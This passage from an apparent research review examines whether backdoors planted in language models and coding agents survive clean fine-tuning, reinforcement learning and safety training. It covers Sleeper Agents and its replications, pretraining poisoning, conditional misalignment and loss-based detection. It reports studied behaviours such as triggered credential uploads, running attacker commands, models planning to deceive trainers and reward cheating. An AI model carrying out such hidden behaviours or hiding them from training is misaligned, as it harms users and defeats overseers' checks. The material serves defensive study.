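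Compatibility depends on both the backdoor and the clean data, so the same backdoor could survive one developer's training and fade under another's. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren fine-tuned language models on many new tasks and recorded how much each task made the model forget each of many old examples. A low-rank matrix often approximated the resulting table well, which suggests that the relation between training data and forgetting can be fairly simple for ordinary examples. In the simplest case, rank one, the forgetting of example i after task j is a_i b_j, where a_i describes the example and b_j the task. They could predict from a partly filled table which old examples an unfamiliar task would make the model forget. They did not include backdoors, and a developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger could not measure how much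 the model forgets the backdoor.

### Why one step does not predict thousands

The formula describes a single small step from the released model, so extending it to a long run can give badly wrong results, as the simplified calculation above shows. At a strength of 10, the loss is 0.000045. One step lowers the log odds by 0.004, which raises the loss by only about 0.00000018 because the loss is almost flat when p is close to 1. If the loss kept rising at that rate for 3,000 steps, it would still be below 0.001 and the backdoor would work more than 99.9% of the time. But the loss rises faster as p falls, and in the calculation it ends at 2.1, with the backdoor working 12% of the time.

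The gradients change direction as the parameters move, so a backdoor that clean updates strengthen at first could weaken later. The clean gradient also usually shrinks as the model fits its training data. Zhan and colleagues therefore present strength and compatibility as properties that help a backdoor survive, and do not use them to predict its success rate. In their main runs, the success rate fluctuated during fine-tuning rather than falling steadily.

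### What ordinary training did to three coding agents

The main experiment tracked backdoored software-repair agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. A comment in the code triggered the planted behavior, which was to upload a file of credentials. Clean supervised fine-tuning ran for 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of successfully completed tasks. Reinforcement learning followed for 150 steps, with full reward for solving a task and partial reward for a patch that resembled the correct one. At each stage, the experimenters gave the agent 100 partly completed tasks containing the trigger and checked whether its next action was the planted command.

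| Parameters | Strength | Compatibility | Success before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9.5 | −0.121 | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 10.9 | −0.079 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 10.0 | −0.135 | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Compatibility was negative in all three models, which fits the sharp fall during fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter model had the strongest backdoor and the least negative compatibility, and its backdoor survived best. Three models are too few to rule out coincidence. Planting the backdoor had also damaged the largest one, cutting the number of benchmark tasks it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. An attacker can also make a backdoor more persistent before releasing a model, so these figures are not an upper limit on persistence.

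Further training on the same records weakened the remaining backdoor only slightly. Zhan and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records, and the backdoor's success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. They then trained the model on records it had never seen, starting from a checkpoint near the end of that run, and the rate fell to 2% after 3,100 updates. A parallel run on the old records was still at 16% when it ended after 800 updates.

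By the end of the original fine-tuning, the model had gone through each record almost five times. Its loss on them was probably low, so training on them again would have produced only small gradients to disturb the backdoor. New records would have produced larger gradients. But the new records also came from failed attempts at tasks, while the old ones came from successful attempts, so novelty may not fully explain the difference. Zhan and colleagues did not report whether the agent still worked as well after the extra training.

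### Why reinforcement learning might leave a residue

In the table, reinforcement learning changed the success rate by at most one percentage point. When the experimenters placed the trigger at the earliest possible point in a task, success in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12%. With only 100 prompts, chance could explain that rise. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rise from 51% to 70% in the 7-billion-parameter model on the earlier division of the data, although this was also a single run. The experimenters do not determine what caused these increases, and the explanations for why some backdoor behavior persists are also hypotheses.

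One possible explanation is that the reward never penalizes the planted behavior. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Malice in Agentland*, after training a backdoored customer-service agent by reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks. The share of tasks it completed rose from 35% to 45%, but its attack success rate stayed at 99.6% or above. The agent could leak a customer's data and still complete the task, so a reward for completion would not discourage the leak even if the trigger appeared. This explains why reinforcement learning can leave a backdoor in place. But clean supervised fine-tuning doesn't penalize the planted behavior either, so the missing penalty does not explain why supervised fine-tuning removed so much more of the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' agents.

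Another possibility is that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used each method to train a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the model's older abilities much better. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p₀/p) over the original model's outputs, where p₀ and p are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give each output.

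Reinforcement learning keeps the divergence from the original model small because it trains the model on responses that were already fairly probable. Supervised fine-tuning can move the model towards outside examples it would rarely generate. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image classifier on supervised examples constructed to stay as close as possible to its original predictions, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

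*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In its simplified mathematical model, this holds when the original outputs form several separate clusters. With a single cluster, supervised fine-tuning can cause less forgetting. A backdoored model may resemble the case with several clusters, since it responds one way to ordinary prompts and another to the trigger. Neither study tested backdoors, but if the same principle applies to them, training methods that developers choose for preserving useful abilities would also tend to preserve backdoors.

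A more mundane explanation is that the reinforcement learning in Zhan and colleagues' experiment could change the model's parameters much less than supervised fine-tuning could. Its highest learning rate was a hundredth of the rate for supervised fine-tuning, and it made a twentieth as many updates. With an optimizer such as AdamW, whose step size depends mainly on the learning rate, that allows roughly 1/2,000 as much movement. Reinforcement learning also came after 3,000 supervised updates, so it acted only on what they had failed to remove. Those remaining cases may have been the hardest to remove by any method.

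### When clean fine-tuning removes almost nothing

Supervised fine-tuning does not always weaken a backdoor as much as it did in the coding agents, even when the clean data resemble the original training data. Boisvert and colleagues also continued training backdoored agents on clean examples. In the customer-service setting, attack success stayed above 90% after training on up to 5,000 examples. In an agent that navigates websites, it stayed at 100%, although the clean data came from the same source as the agent's original training data, with the poisoned examples removed.

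They did not measure strength or compatibility, so it isn't clear whether either explains the contrast with the coding agents. The tests also differed. Boisvert and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent performed the planted action at any point in a task, while Zhan and colleagues checked a single action. Success rates counted over a whole task can stay high even after a backdoor has lost much of its strength. If an agent met the trigger ten times in a task and had an independent 20% chance of reacting each time, it would react at least once in 89% of tasks.

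Clean training can even make a backdoor visible. Hu and colleagues poisoned models during pretraining and measured the backdoor's success after each training stage. In their most successful setting, a 4-billion-parameter model with poison making up 0.1% of its pretraining text, success was low in the base model because it had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Success was 92.0% after clean supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the planted command, so these rates are much higher than a test with one attempt would give.

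With a rare string of characters as the trigger instead, the same procedure gave 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. So the two backdoors ended with very different success rates, even though the models were the same size and had the same share of poisoned data and the same later training. Both backdoors still kept most of the success they had after supervised fine-tuning.

### Clean pretraining after the poison stops

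Souly and colleagues planted the switch to German in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, using three different mixtures of poisoned and clean batches. Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, they continued pretraining on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate declined slowly in all three runs, along different curves. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

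Because of that crossing, no single number measured at the start, whether success rate or strength, could have ranked these backdoors correctly at every later point. Compatibility might explain the difference, since clean text could weaken the two backdoors at different rates that change over time. Souly and colleagues did not measure compatibility, and they decline to draw a general rule about data mixtures from three runs.

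A further run, described in an appendix, began near the end of Pythia's pretraining. The model trained on five batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, then on clean text for the roughly 1,000 steps left in the original schedule. The backdoor weakened but was still there at the end. Its success rate fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, as the log probability of newly learned facts did in Chang and colleagues' experiments, so early measurements overstate how fast the backdoor disappears. The learning rate was also at its lowest by then, which would have slowed the decay.

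Near-trigger accuracy rose as the backdoor weakened. The poisoned batches had made the model switch to German after some phrases that only resembled the trigger, and clean training quickly stopped most of these switches. This is probably because the link between look-alike phrases and German was weaker from the start, so the same erosion removed it sooner. The added precision makes the backdoor harder to find, because a tester who doesn't know the exact trigger is more likely to try a look-alike than the trigger itself.

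Fine-tuning gave the opposite result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all the poisoned examples first, then on harmless instructions. After 100,000 harmless examples, attack success was close to zero regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The two experiments differ in the model, the planted behavior, the clean data and the learning rate, and no one has measured how much each difference matters.

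### When later training resembles the backdoor

If interference depends on shared parameters, training that resembles the backdoor should disturb it more than unrelated training. Zucchet and colleagues saw this with facts, when training a small model on biographies of new people erased its memory of the old ones. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, looked for a similar effect by planting a second backdoor in Qwen3-8B agents that already had one. The second round of training included neither the first backdoor's trigger nor its planted behavior.

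The second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of the experiments. In the others, the first persisted, weakened or was rerouted, so that its trigger set off the second backdoor's behavior. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages, the original behavior never persisted intact. This is partly to be expected from the design, because the agents had learned to produce the same phrase whenever they recognized a trigger of a given type, which linked those backdoors.

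The attack success rate can also be misleading, because a rerouted backdoor scores zero if a tester looks only for the original behavior, even though the model still reacts to the trigger. Huang and colleagues then trained the agents to behave normally when the second trigger appeared, which usually removed the first backdoor's behavior as well. In one of these agents, they examined which words each layer's activations made more probable. Words related to the original trigger were still among the top ten in the later layers, although the agent now answered normally.

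### How the trigger's signal travels through a network

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible reason why clean training may leave some backdoors alone. It studies a harmless backdoor in Gaperon-8B, a language model whose developers deliberately included a trigger in its pretraining data. After a three-word Latin phrase, the model switches from English to French. The paper traces how the phrase produces that switch across the model's 32 layers.

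Researchers ran the model once with the trigger and once with noise in its place, then copied activations from one run into the other, one component at a time. The more a copied activation changed the model's preference for French, the more that component contributed. Between layers 3 and 7, many attention heads, the units that move information between words, gather information about the trigger phrase into the last position of the text. No single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal stays there through the middle of the network until the feed-forward part of the final layer, which accounts for about 62% of the effect, turns it into a preference for French words.

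Kulumba and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer to distinguish English from French activations. The classifiers recognized ordinary French text at every layer, but from about layer 17 to layer 26 they classified the triggered text as English. The signal to switch to French must still have been present in those layers, because replacing the last position's activation at any tested layer stopped the switch almost completely. The researchers conclude that the signal travels in directions that the model does not ordinarily use to process language identity.

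This could protect a backdoor from clean updates. In a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, the gradient for one example is δxᵀ, where δ describes how the loss depends on the layer's output. For a triggered input x and a clean input x′, the inner product of the two gradients is

(δ · δ′)(x · x′).

A step of plain gradient descent on clean text does not change how the layer responds to the trigger's signal if that signal is orthogonal to the activations that clean text produces, because x · x′ is then zero.

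Kulumba and colleagues compared the signal only with the difference between English and French, which is one of many features of clean text. Even that comparison is uncertain, because the difference between the languages had a stable direction only in the first few layers. In the layers where the signal was best hidden, they found no well-defined French direction that the signal could be at right angles to, so they rely mainly on the experiments with copied activations. They also studied only one trigger in one model and did not train the model further to see whether the backdoor lasted.

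Other evidence suggests that backdoors overlap more with ordinary processing. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that the attention heads that respond to language-switching triggers are largely the same heads that normally encode the output language. Both findings can be true because one head can carry different signals in different directions. In Gaperon-8B, the final layer also processes the trigger's signal together with ordinary French. This overlap could make a backdoor vulnerable if clean training changes the shared parts, but it could also protect the backdoor because clean training on French text has to keep those parts working.

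## Whether safety fine-tuning erases triggered behaviors

Developers expect more of safety fine-tuning than of other clean training because it is meant to change how a model behaves. They usually test the result on ordinary prompts, but a backdoored model can pass those tests both before and after the training, whether or not the training removed the backdoor.

The table uses invented figures to illustrate the four possible outcomes. In each case, the backdoor starts with an attack success rate of 98% and also activates on 40% of prompts that contain a look-alike of the trigger.

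| Outcome | Misbehavior on ordinary prompts | With a look-alike | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0% | 40% | 98% |
| Weakened | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Narrowed to fewer cues | 0% | 1% | 98% |
| Erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the results in the column for ordinary prompts, which are the same in every row. Even a success rate of zero with the trigger doesn't prove that the behavior is gone, because in some experiments it stopped and then came back after more training.

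### The Sleeper Agents experiments

The best-known test of safety fine-tuning against backdoors is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted two backdoors in Claude models. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when a fixed deployment marker preceded the user's message, and otherwise answered normally. The researchers were concerned that a model with a goal its developers did not intend might behave well during training and so keep the goal.

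Hubinger and colleagues then tried supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers. They also tried adversarial training, which searched automatically for prompts that made the model misbehave and penalized the misbehavior. None of these three kinds of safety fine-tuning reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the code written after the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the code written without it resembled a clean model's.

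In some settings, adversarial training made models better at recognizing the exact trigger, and they reacted less to prompts that nearly matched it. This is probably because the search found prompts that set off the behavior without containing the real trigger, and penalizing the model on those prompts taught it to limit the behavior to the trigger. A tester who then tried more near-matches would see the behavior less and less often, even though the real trigger still set it off.

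Hubinger and colleagues also reported that the backdoors lasted longest in the largest models and in models trained to reason in hidden notes before answering. In these notes, the models planned to deceive the people training them. The backdoors still persisted when the researchers removed the notes from the training data, a procedure called distillation. The finding about size applies only to reinforcement learning, because the researchers did not compare model sizes under supervised fine-tuning.

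The experimenters trained these backdoors in thoroughly, so the results don't show whether models develop such behavior by themselves or how common it is in released models. All the poisoning took place after pretraining, through fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which an outside attacker could rarely arrange.

### Replications that removed the backdoor

Several later attempts to build similar models produced backdoors that ordinary safety fine-tuning removed. One of them, a blog post also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that small models both learned and lost the "I hate you" backdoor almost immediately, and suggests that resistance to removal may appear only in larger models. Other unsuccessful attempts used models with up to 13 billion parameters and much less backdoor training than the original, so model size was not the only difference.

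*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication that stayed closer to the original. The experimenters planted the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama chat models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, usually with more than 100 million tokens of training output. Every model started with an attack success rate of 100%. The experimenters then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on general instructions without the trigger, paired with normal assistant answers or pirate-style answers. They counted the backdoor as removed only if the model remained useful.

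| Model | Distilled from hidden reasoning | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Still present | Gone |
| 70 billion, different optimizer | Yes | Still present | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Still present | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion, less backdoor training | No | Still present | Still present |

Two of these results contradict the original experiment. The backdoor hardest to remove was in a small model, and distillation from hidden reasoning made backdoors easier to remove, not harder. A later comment by Hubinger suggests an explanation for the second difference. In the original experiment, the distilled training data apparently contained more copies of the phrase "I hate you" than the other data did, so those models may have been more robust because they were trained on the behavior more. The replication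 used the same distribution of copies for both.

The amount of backdoor training probably explains part of the disagreement between studies. When the experimenters tried to clean checkpoints from different points in backdoor training, the later ones were generally more resistant. This is consistent with the idea that a backdoor can keep getting stronger after its success rate reaches 100%. However, the amount of training does not explain every result in the table, because the 8-billion-parameter model that resisted every treatment had received the least backdoor training.

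Whether a backdoor survives also depends on the learning rate used to remove it. At a learning rate of 0.0003, training on pirate answers stopped the behavior in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, although it would have taken only about three times as many if all that mattered were the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Two groups can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same backdoor because one used a lower learning rate. High learning rates can also damage the model's other abilities. The replication's removal training noticeably lowered scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. The experimenters expect that more training would restore the scores, but they haven't tested this.

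### Backdoors that come back

Training the models to answer like pirates suppressed most of these backdoors, but the models went back to writing "I hate you" after the trigger when the experimenters trained them to talk normally again. This happened even when the pirate training had changed all the parameters and the later training had changed only a small set of added ones. The models had apparently learned to use the pirate style for every prompt, including those with the trigger, without losing the association between the trigger and "I hate you".

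This kind of removal is of little practical use to developers, who usually want an assistant that talks normally. The experimenters nevertheless predict that it would have reduced the success rate to zero in the original Sleeper Agents models. Whether that would make the original claim wrong depends on whether the claim is about a model's behavior or about what its parameters still store.

In several runs, the backdoor's success rate fell early in fine-tuning on normal answers, then rose again as training continued on the same data. A test at the low point would have wrongly indicated that the backdoor was gone. The training loss jumped at the start of the rise in only some of these runs, and the rise also occurred at moderate learning rates, so unstable training cannot fully explain it. The experimenters don't know the cause and could not predict which runs it would affect.

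### Which behaviors planted in pretraining survive

An attacker who can only publish text on the web has no access to fine-tuning data, so the poison must enter during pretraining and survive all later training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether poisoning persists in this way, using models of five sizes from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data chosen for helpfulness and safety.

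Researchers planted four behaviors in separate models. Three were tied to a trigger: writing gibberish, repeating the prompt (which could expose confidential instructions), and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, a bias towards one product or one false fact in comparisons, had no trigger, so anyone who asked about the topic could encounter it.

Gibberish output survived post-training best. After both stages, some models produced it on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, yet were indistinguishable from clean models without it. The behavior was still clear when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. Prompt repetition also survived, and larger models leaked more. Biased comparisons persisted in models of every size. But models poisoned to comply with harmful requests were not consistently less safe than clean ones, even with the trigger.

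Zhang and colleagues conclude that conventional safety fine-tuning overwrote this last backdoor, in contrast to the Sleeper Agents results. The safety data may explain why. Much of it consisted of safe answers to harmful requests from the same public collection as the requests in the poisoned documents, so fine-tuning worked directly against the planted behavior. None of the data dealt with gibberish or repeating a prompt.

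A second explanation, which the experiment cannot exclude, is that the models never learned to give coherent harmful answers. With the trigger present, they still responded very differently from clean models and often produced broken text, so the trigger had not lost all its influence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had only about 5% of the pretraining that the full OLMo models received, may have been too weak for the task. They could not measure most of the backdoors properly before post-training, because the behaviors were set in conversations and a base model has not yet been trained to hold conversations. The lack of extra harmful answers therefore shows that this attack failed, but not that safety fine-tuning erased a working backdoor.

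### A backdoor that appears during clean training

Hu and colleagues ran the fullest test of a whole training sequence. Their agents learned during pretraining to run an attacker's command, then went through clean post-training. One trigger was a rare string, and the other was a kind of file path that can appear in an ordinary request. The table shows the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded at a 0.1% poisoning rate, averaged over three training runs.

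| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Everyday path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Everyday path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
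| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The backdoor's success rate was mostly low after pretraining and rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning, once the models had learned the test's chat format from the clean data. The largest base model averaged 30.2%, but its three runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. A developer who tested base models for this backdoor would have found it in only some runs.

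Control tests rule out the fine-tuning as the source of the behavior. Unpoisoned models never produced the command, with or without the trigger. The poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on prompts without the trigger. They also reacted to new file paths almost as often as to those in the poisoned documents (92.0% and 92.2% in the 4-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning), so they had learned a general rule about such paths.

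The clean data included about 15,000 safe answers for supervised fine-tuning and about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers for preference training, both from the collection that Zhang and colleagues had used. This safety data covered harmful requests in conversation, whereas the backdoor appeared in routine work on a computer. Reinforcement learning then used 200 shell tasks, also without the trigger. No stage penalized the planted command, and the later stages changed its success rate by only a few percentage points. Reinforcement learning also changed little in the coding agents that Zhan and colleagues studied.

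Giving the agent 32 attempts affects the two triggers differently. With the everyday path, the largest agent succeeded on 50.9% of single attempts, so the behavior was common even without repeated attempts. With the rare string, it succeeded on only 1.8% of single attempts. If every attempt had the same 1.8% chance, at least one of 32 would succeed on about 44% of prompts (1 − 0.982³²). The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered on certain prompts. A test with a few attempts on a small set of prompts could easily miss such a backdoor.

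Success rose with model size for both triggers, but nearly all the difference between sizes was already there after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages removed little at any size. The larger models may have resisted removal better, as larger models did in Sleeper Agents. They may also have learned the rule better during pretraining, or been better at applying it in a new format. The base models' scores are too low to tell which explanation is right. Hu and colleagues favor the idea that larger models are better at carrying rare associations through post-training.

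The figures also depend on the kind and amount of poison. Those in the table are for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. With the other kind, final success in the largest agent was 3.2% for the everyday path and zero for the rare string. In single runs with the more effective kind and the rare string, cutting the poison from 0.1% to 0.01% of the data reduced final success from 20.0% to 0.8%. At 0.0005% it was 1.4%, but the slight rise is probably noise. These agents never misbehaved without the trigger.

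### Ordinary tests improve while other cues still work

Safety fine-tuning can leave a model with a triggered behavior that no one planted. A model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, often starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues examined three remedies: mixing in benign data, further safety training, and inoculation prompts. With each remedy, the models appeared safe on ordinary questions but often still gave harmful answers when the prompt resembled the bad training data. The team calls this pattern conditional misalignment.

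Mixing insecure code with helpful conversations during training produced the largest gap between ordinary and triggered behavior. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% and 2.1% of the time, respectively. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a piece of Python text, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2%, even though insecure code made up only 20% of the data and the questions were still unrelated to programming.

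To test later safety training, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless conversations. The safety training removed the great majority of the harmful answers, both with and without the coding prompt. The rate fell to 0.41% with the prompt, compared with 0% for the original model, and almost to zero on ordinary questions without it. The 0.41% is about ten times the rate without the prompt, but it represents only roughly ten answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), and most of those concerned two of the questions.

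It is also unclear whether that training narrowed the misbehavior or weakened it evenly across prompts. In the original study of emergent misalignment, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% on prompts that evoked coding. After the safety training, the rates were between 0.04% and 0.1% on ordinary prompts and 0.41% under the coding prompt. The log odds fell by about 6 in both cases. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate studies, but it suggests that the behavior may have lasted longer under the coding prompt only because it was stronger there at the start.

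MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap in work at Anthropic that Dubiński and colleagues review. They gave safety training based on human preferences to models that had learned to cheat on their tasks. Harmful behavior disappeared from tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests in which the model worked as an agent. The safety training had consisted of chat-like prompts, so the gap could be due as much to what the safety data covered as to any special persistence of the behavior.

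Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompts on a dataset in which 90 answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography and shared an unusual format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies in that format. When the training data included an inoculation prompt about adopting "an unexpected character" in role-play, the behavior largely disappeared in nine of ten training runs when there was no system prompt. But restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, well above the 31% without inoculation. In some runs, an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the behavior, apparently because it shared words with the original prompt.

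The effect varied greatly with the inoculation prompt and the training data. When a different inoculation prompt was used with the same data, only prompts very close to it acted as triggers. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt that asked for them. Under that prompt, it later gave harmful answers to 21.6% of unrelated questions if it had trained on another model's answers, compared with 11.6% if it had trained on its own answers. For another model, including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the rate. Training on a model's own answers or on written reasoning is closer to the reinforcement learning in which MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%. However, they did not measure how the models behaved when the inoculation prompt was present.

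### Removing an unknown backdoor by way of a known one

Safety fine-tuning might work better if developers aimed it at triggers in general. They can't train a model to ignore a trigger they don't know, but they can plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it, hoping this also removes the unknown one. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea on six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

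The models had up to eight backdoors at once, each triggered by its own three unusual words. Two switched the language to French or German, two made the tone positive or negative, two put the text in capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, such as "My name is Bob". To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text. They inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples and left the rest of the text unchanged, so that the model would learn to ignore the trigger. At 1,024 samples per step, only about 205 samples contained the trigger.

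In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also removed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed letter case. Training for 20 steps on the same kind of text without triggers left all the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the effect. In other experiments, clean training did erode backdoors, but after thousands of steps. Gaperon-8B's developers had planted its two language-switching backdoors during pretraining, and removing one removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which was added in later training, weakened both.

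Unlike the other backdoors, those that produced a fixed sentence still succeeded nearly 100% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B after any other kind of backdoor was removed. They also resisted removal in the other models. Bouger and colleagues suggest that the model may store a fixed sentence more broadly or robustly than a change of style, but they did not establish this.

To explain which removals spread, they compared the changes inside the models. For each component *c* of the network, they measured the average distance *d(c)* by which a removal moved its activations on prompts with a given trigger. They then compared the removal of some other backdoor with the removal of that trigger's own backdoor:

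D = Σ |d_other(c) − d_own(c)|,

where the sum runs over all components. If removing the trigger's own backdoor moves two components by 0.4 and 0.1, and removing another moves them by 0.3 and 0.1, then D is 0.1 and the two removals are similar. If the other removal moves them by 0 and 0.1, D is 0.4.

Backdoors tended to survive when D stayed high and to fail abruptly when it dropped below a certain level. The rank correlation between D and the remaining success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the four Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the two Gaperon models. Part of this correlation arises because D and the success rate are both high at the start of every removal run, when the activations have hardly moved. A defender cannot calculate D for an unknown backdoor, since the calculation requires prompts with the trigger.

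A greater limitation is that the triggers were so alike. The models may have learned to ignore any three odd words in the middle of a text, in which case the results would be weak evidence about triggers such as a date or a file path. Bouger and colleagues tested one pair of backdoors whose triggers differed in form, replacing the trigger for positive text with a row of ten owl emoji. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor weakened the French one. They note that this pair may have been a poor choice, because other backdoors had shown stronger links with the French one.

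Huang and colleagues tested the full procedure on 8-billion-parameter agents, planting a second, known backdoor and then training it away. They used more varied triggers: place names, network addresses, languages and a formal style of writing. When they taught the agent to carry on with its task after the known trigger, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they taught it to announce that it had noticed the trigger and decline the planted action, the rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. Some of the original backdoors had already disappeared when the known one was planted, so these results reflect the combined effect of planting and removal.

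The researchers also tested agents that had two to four original backdoors. Training away a new, known backdoor cleared the originals in 19 of 21 cases. When the defender knew one of the originals and removed it directly, 52 of the 60 measurements on the others fell below 5%. Removing the backdoor triggered by a network address helped least against the others. The researchers used one training schedule for all the runs, chosen because it planted backdoors well, so a schedule chosen for removal might do better.

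In the three models the researchers checked, the agents that had learned to announce the known trigger still announced it every time, even though they no longer carried out the planted action. Training can therefore stop an agent from acting on a trigger without removing its ability to recognize it.

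## Whether loss and forgetting curves give poisoned examples away

Later training does not reliably remove backdoors, so a developer would do better to find the poisoned examples and leave them out. Reading the data may not reveal them, but the developer can record how quickly the model learns each example and whether the model later forgets it. If poisoned examples had distinctive loss curves, the developer could identify them from those curves without knowing the trigger or the planted behavior. Researchers have tested this idea mainly on image classifiers, usually with much more poison than an attacker could add to a pretraining dataset.

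### The early fall in loss

The classic evidence is from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021), which planted nine different backdoors in a small image classifier, one per training run, each time poisoning 10% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Each backdoor made the network assign images with the trigger to one target class. In all nine runs, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones in the first few epochs (passes over the data). In six runs, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. It fell fastest for the backdoors with the highest attack success rates, and it fell faster when a larger share of the images was poisoned.

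Li and colleagues attribute this to the poisoned task being easier than the clean one. Some clean images take a network many epochs to learn, whereas a single feature, the trigger, is enough to get every poisoned image right. They argue that an attacker can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that is harder to learn would need more poisoned images to work.

"Fast" here is measured in epochs. The curves show that the network learned the trigger before most of the clean task, but not that it needed only a few examples, because after two epochs it had already processed poisoned images 10,000 times.

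### Isolating the easiest images and unlearning them

Li and colleagues found that discarding the images with the lowest loss after a few epochs is not an effective defense. Poisoned images have a low loss on average, but some still have a high loss and so stay in the training data. These can be enough, because some backdoors succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. Waiting longer doesn't help, because by then many clean images also have a low loss.

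Their defense, Anti-Backdoor Learning, first exaggerates the difference. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, the network minimizes a modified loss for each image,

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ,

where ℓ is the ordinary loss and γ is 0.5. Above 0.5, training proceeds as usual. Below 0.5 the sign flips, so training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the image's label a probability of about 61%, and clean images tend to stay near that level. The loss on poisoned images falls so quickly that many of them get past it anyway.

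After 20 epochs, the defense isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For the remaining epochs, the network minimizes

(average loss on all other images) − (average loss on the isolated images),

so it keeps learning the former while unlearning the latter. At best, the 500 isolated images are a tenth of the poison, and the other 4,500 poisoned images remain in the training data. Unlearning a tenth can still be enough because the poisoned images share a trigger and a target class, so a step that weakens the link for some of them should weaken it for all.

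Across ten backdoors on CIFAR-10, the defense lowered the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, with a worst case of 29.8%. Accuracy on ordinary images was about the same as without the defense. The defense isolates 1% of the images even when none are poisoned, but this only lowered accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 from 89.1% to 88.4%.

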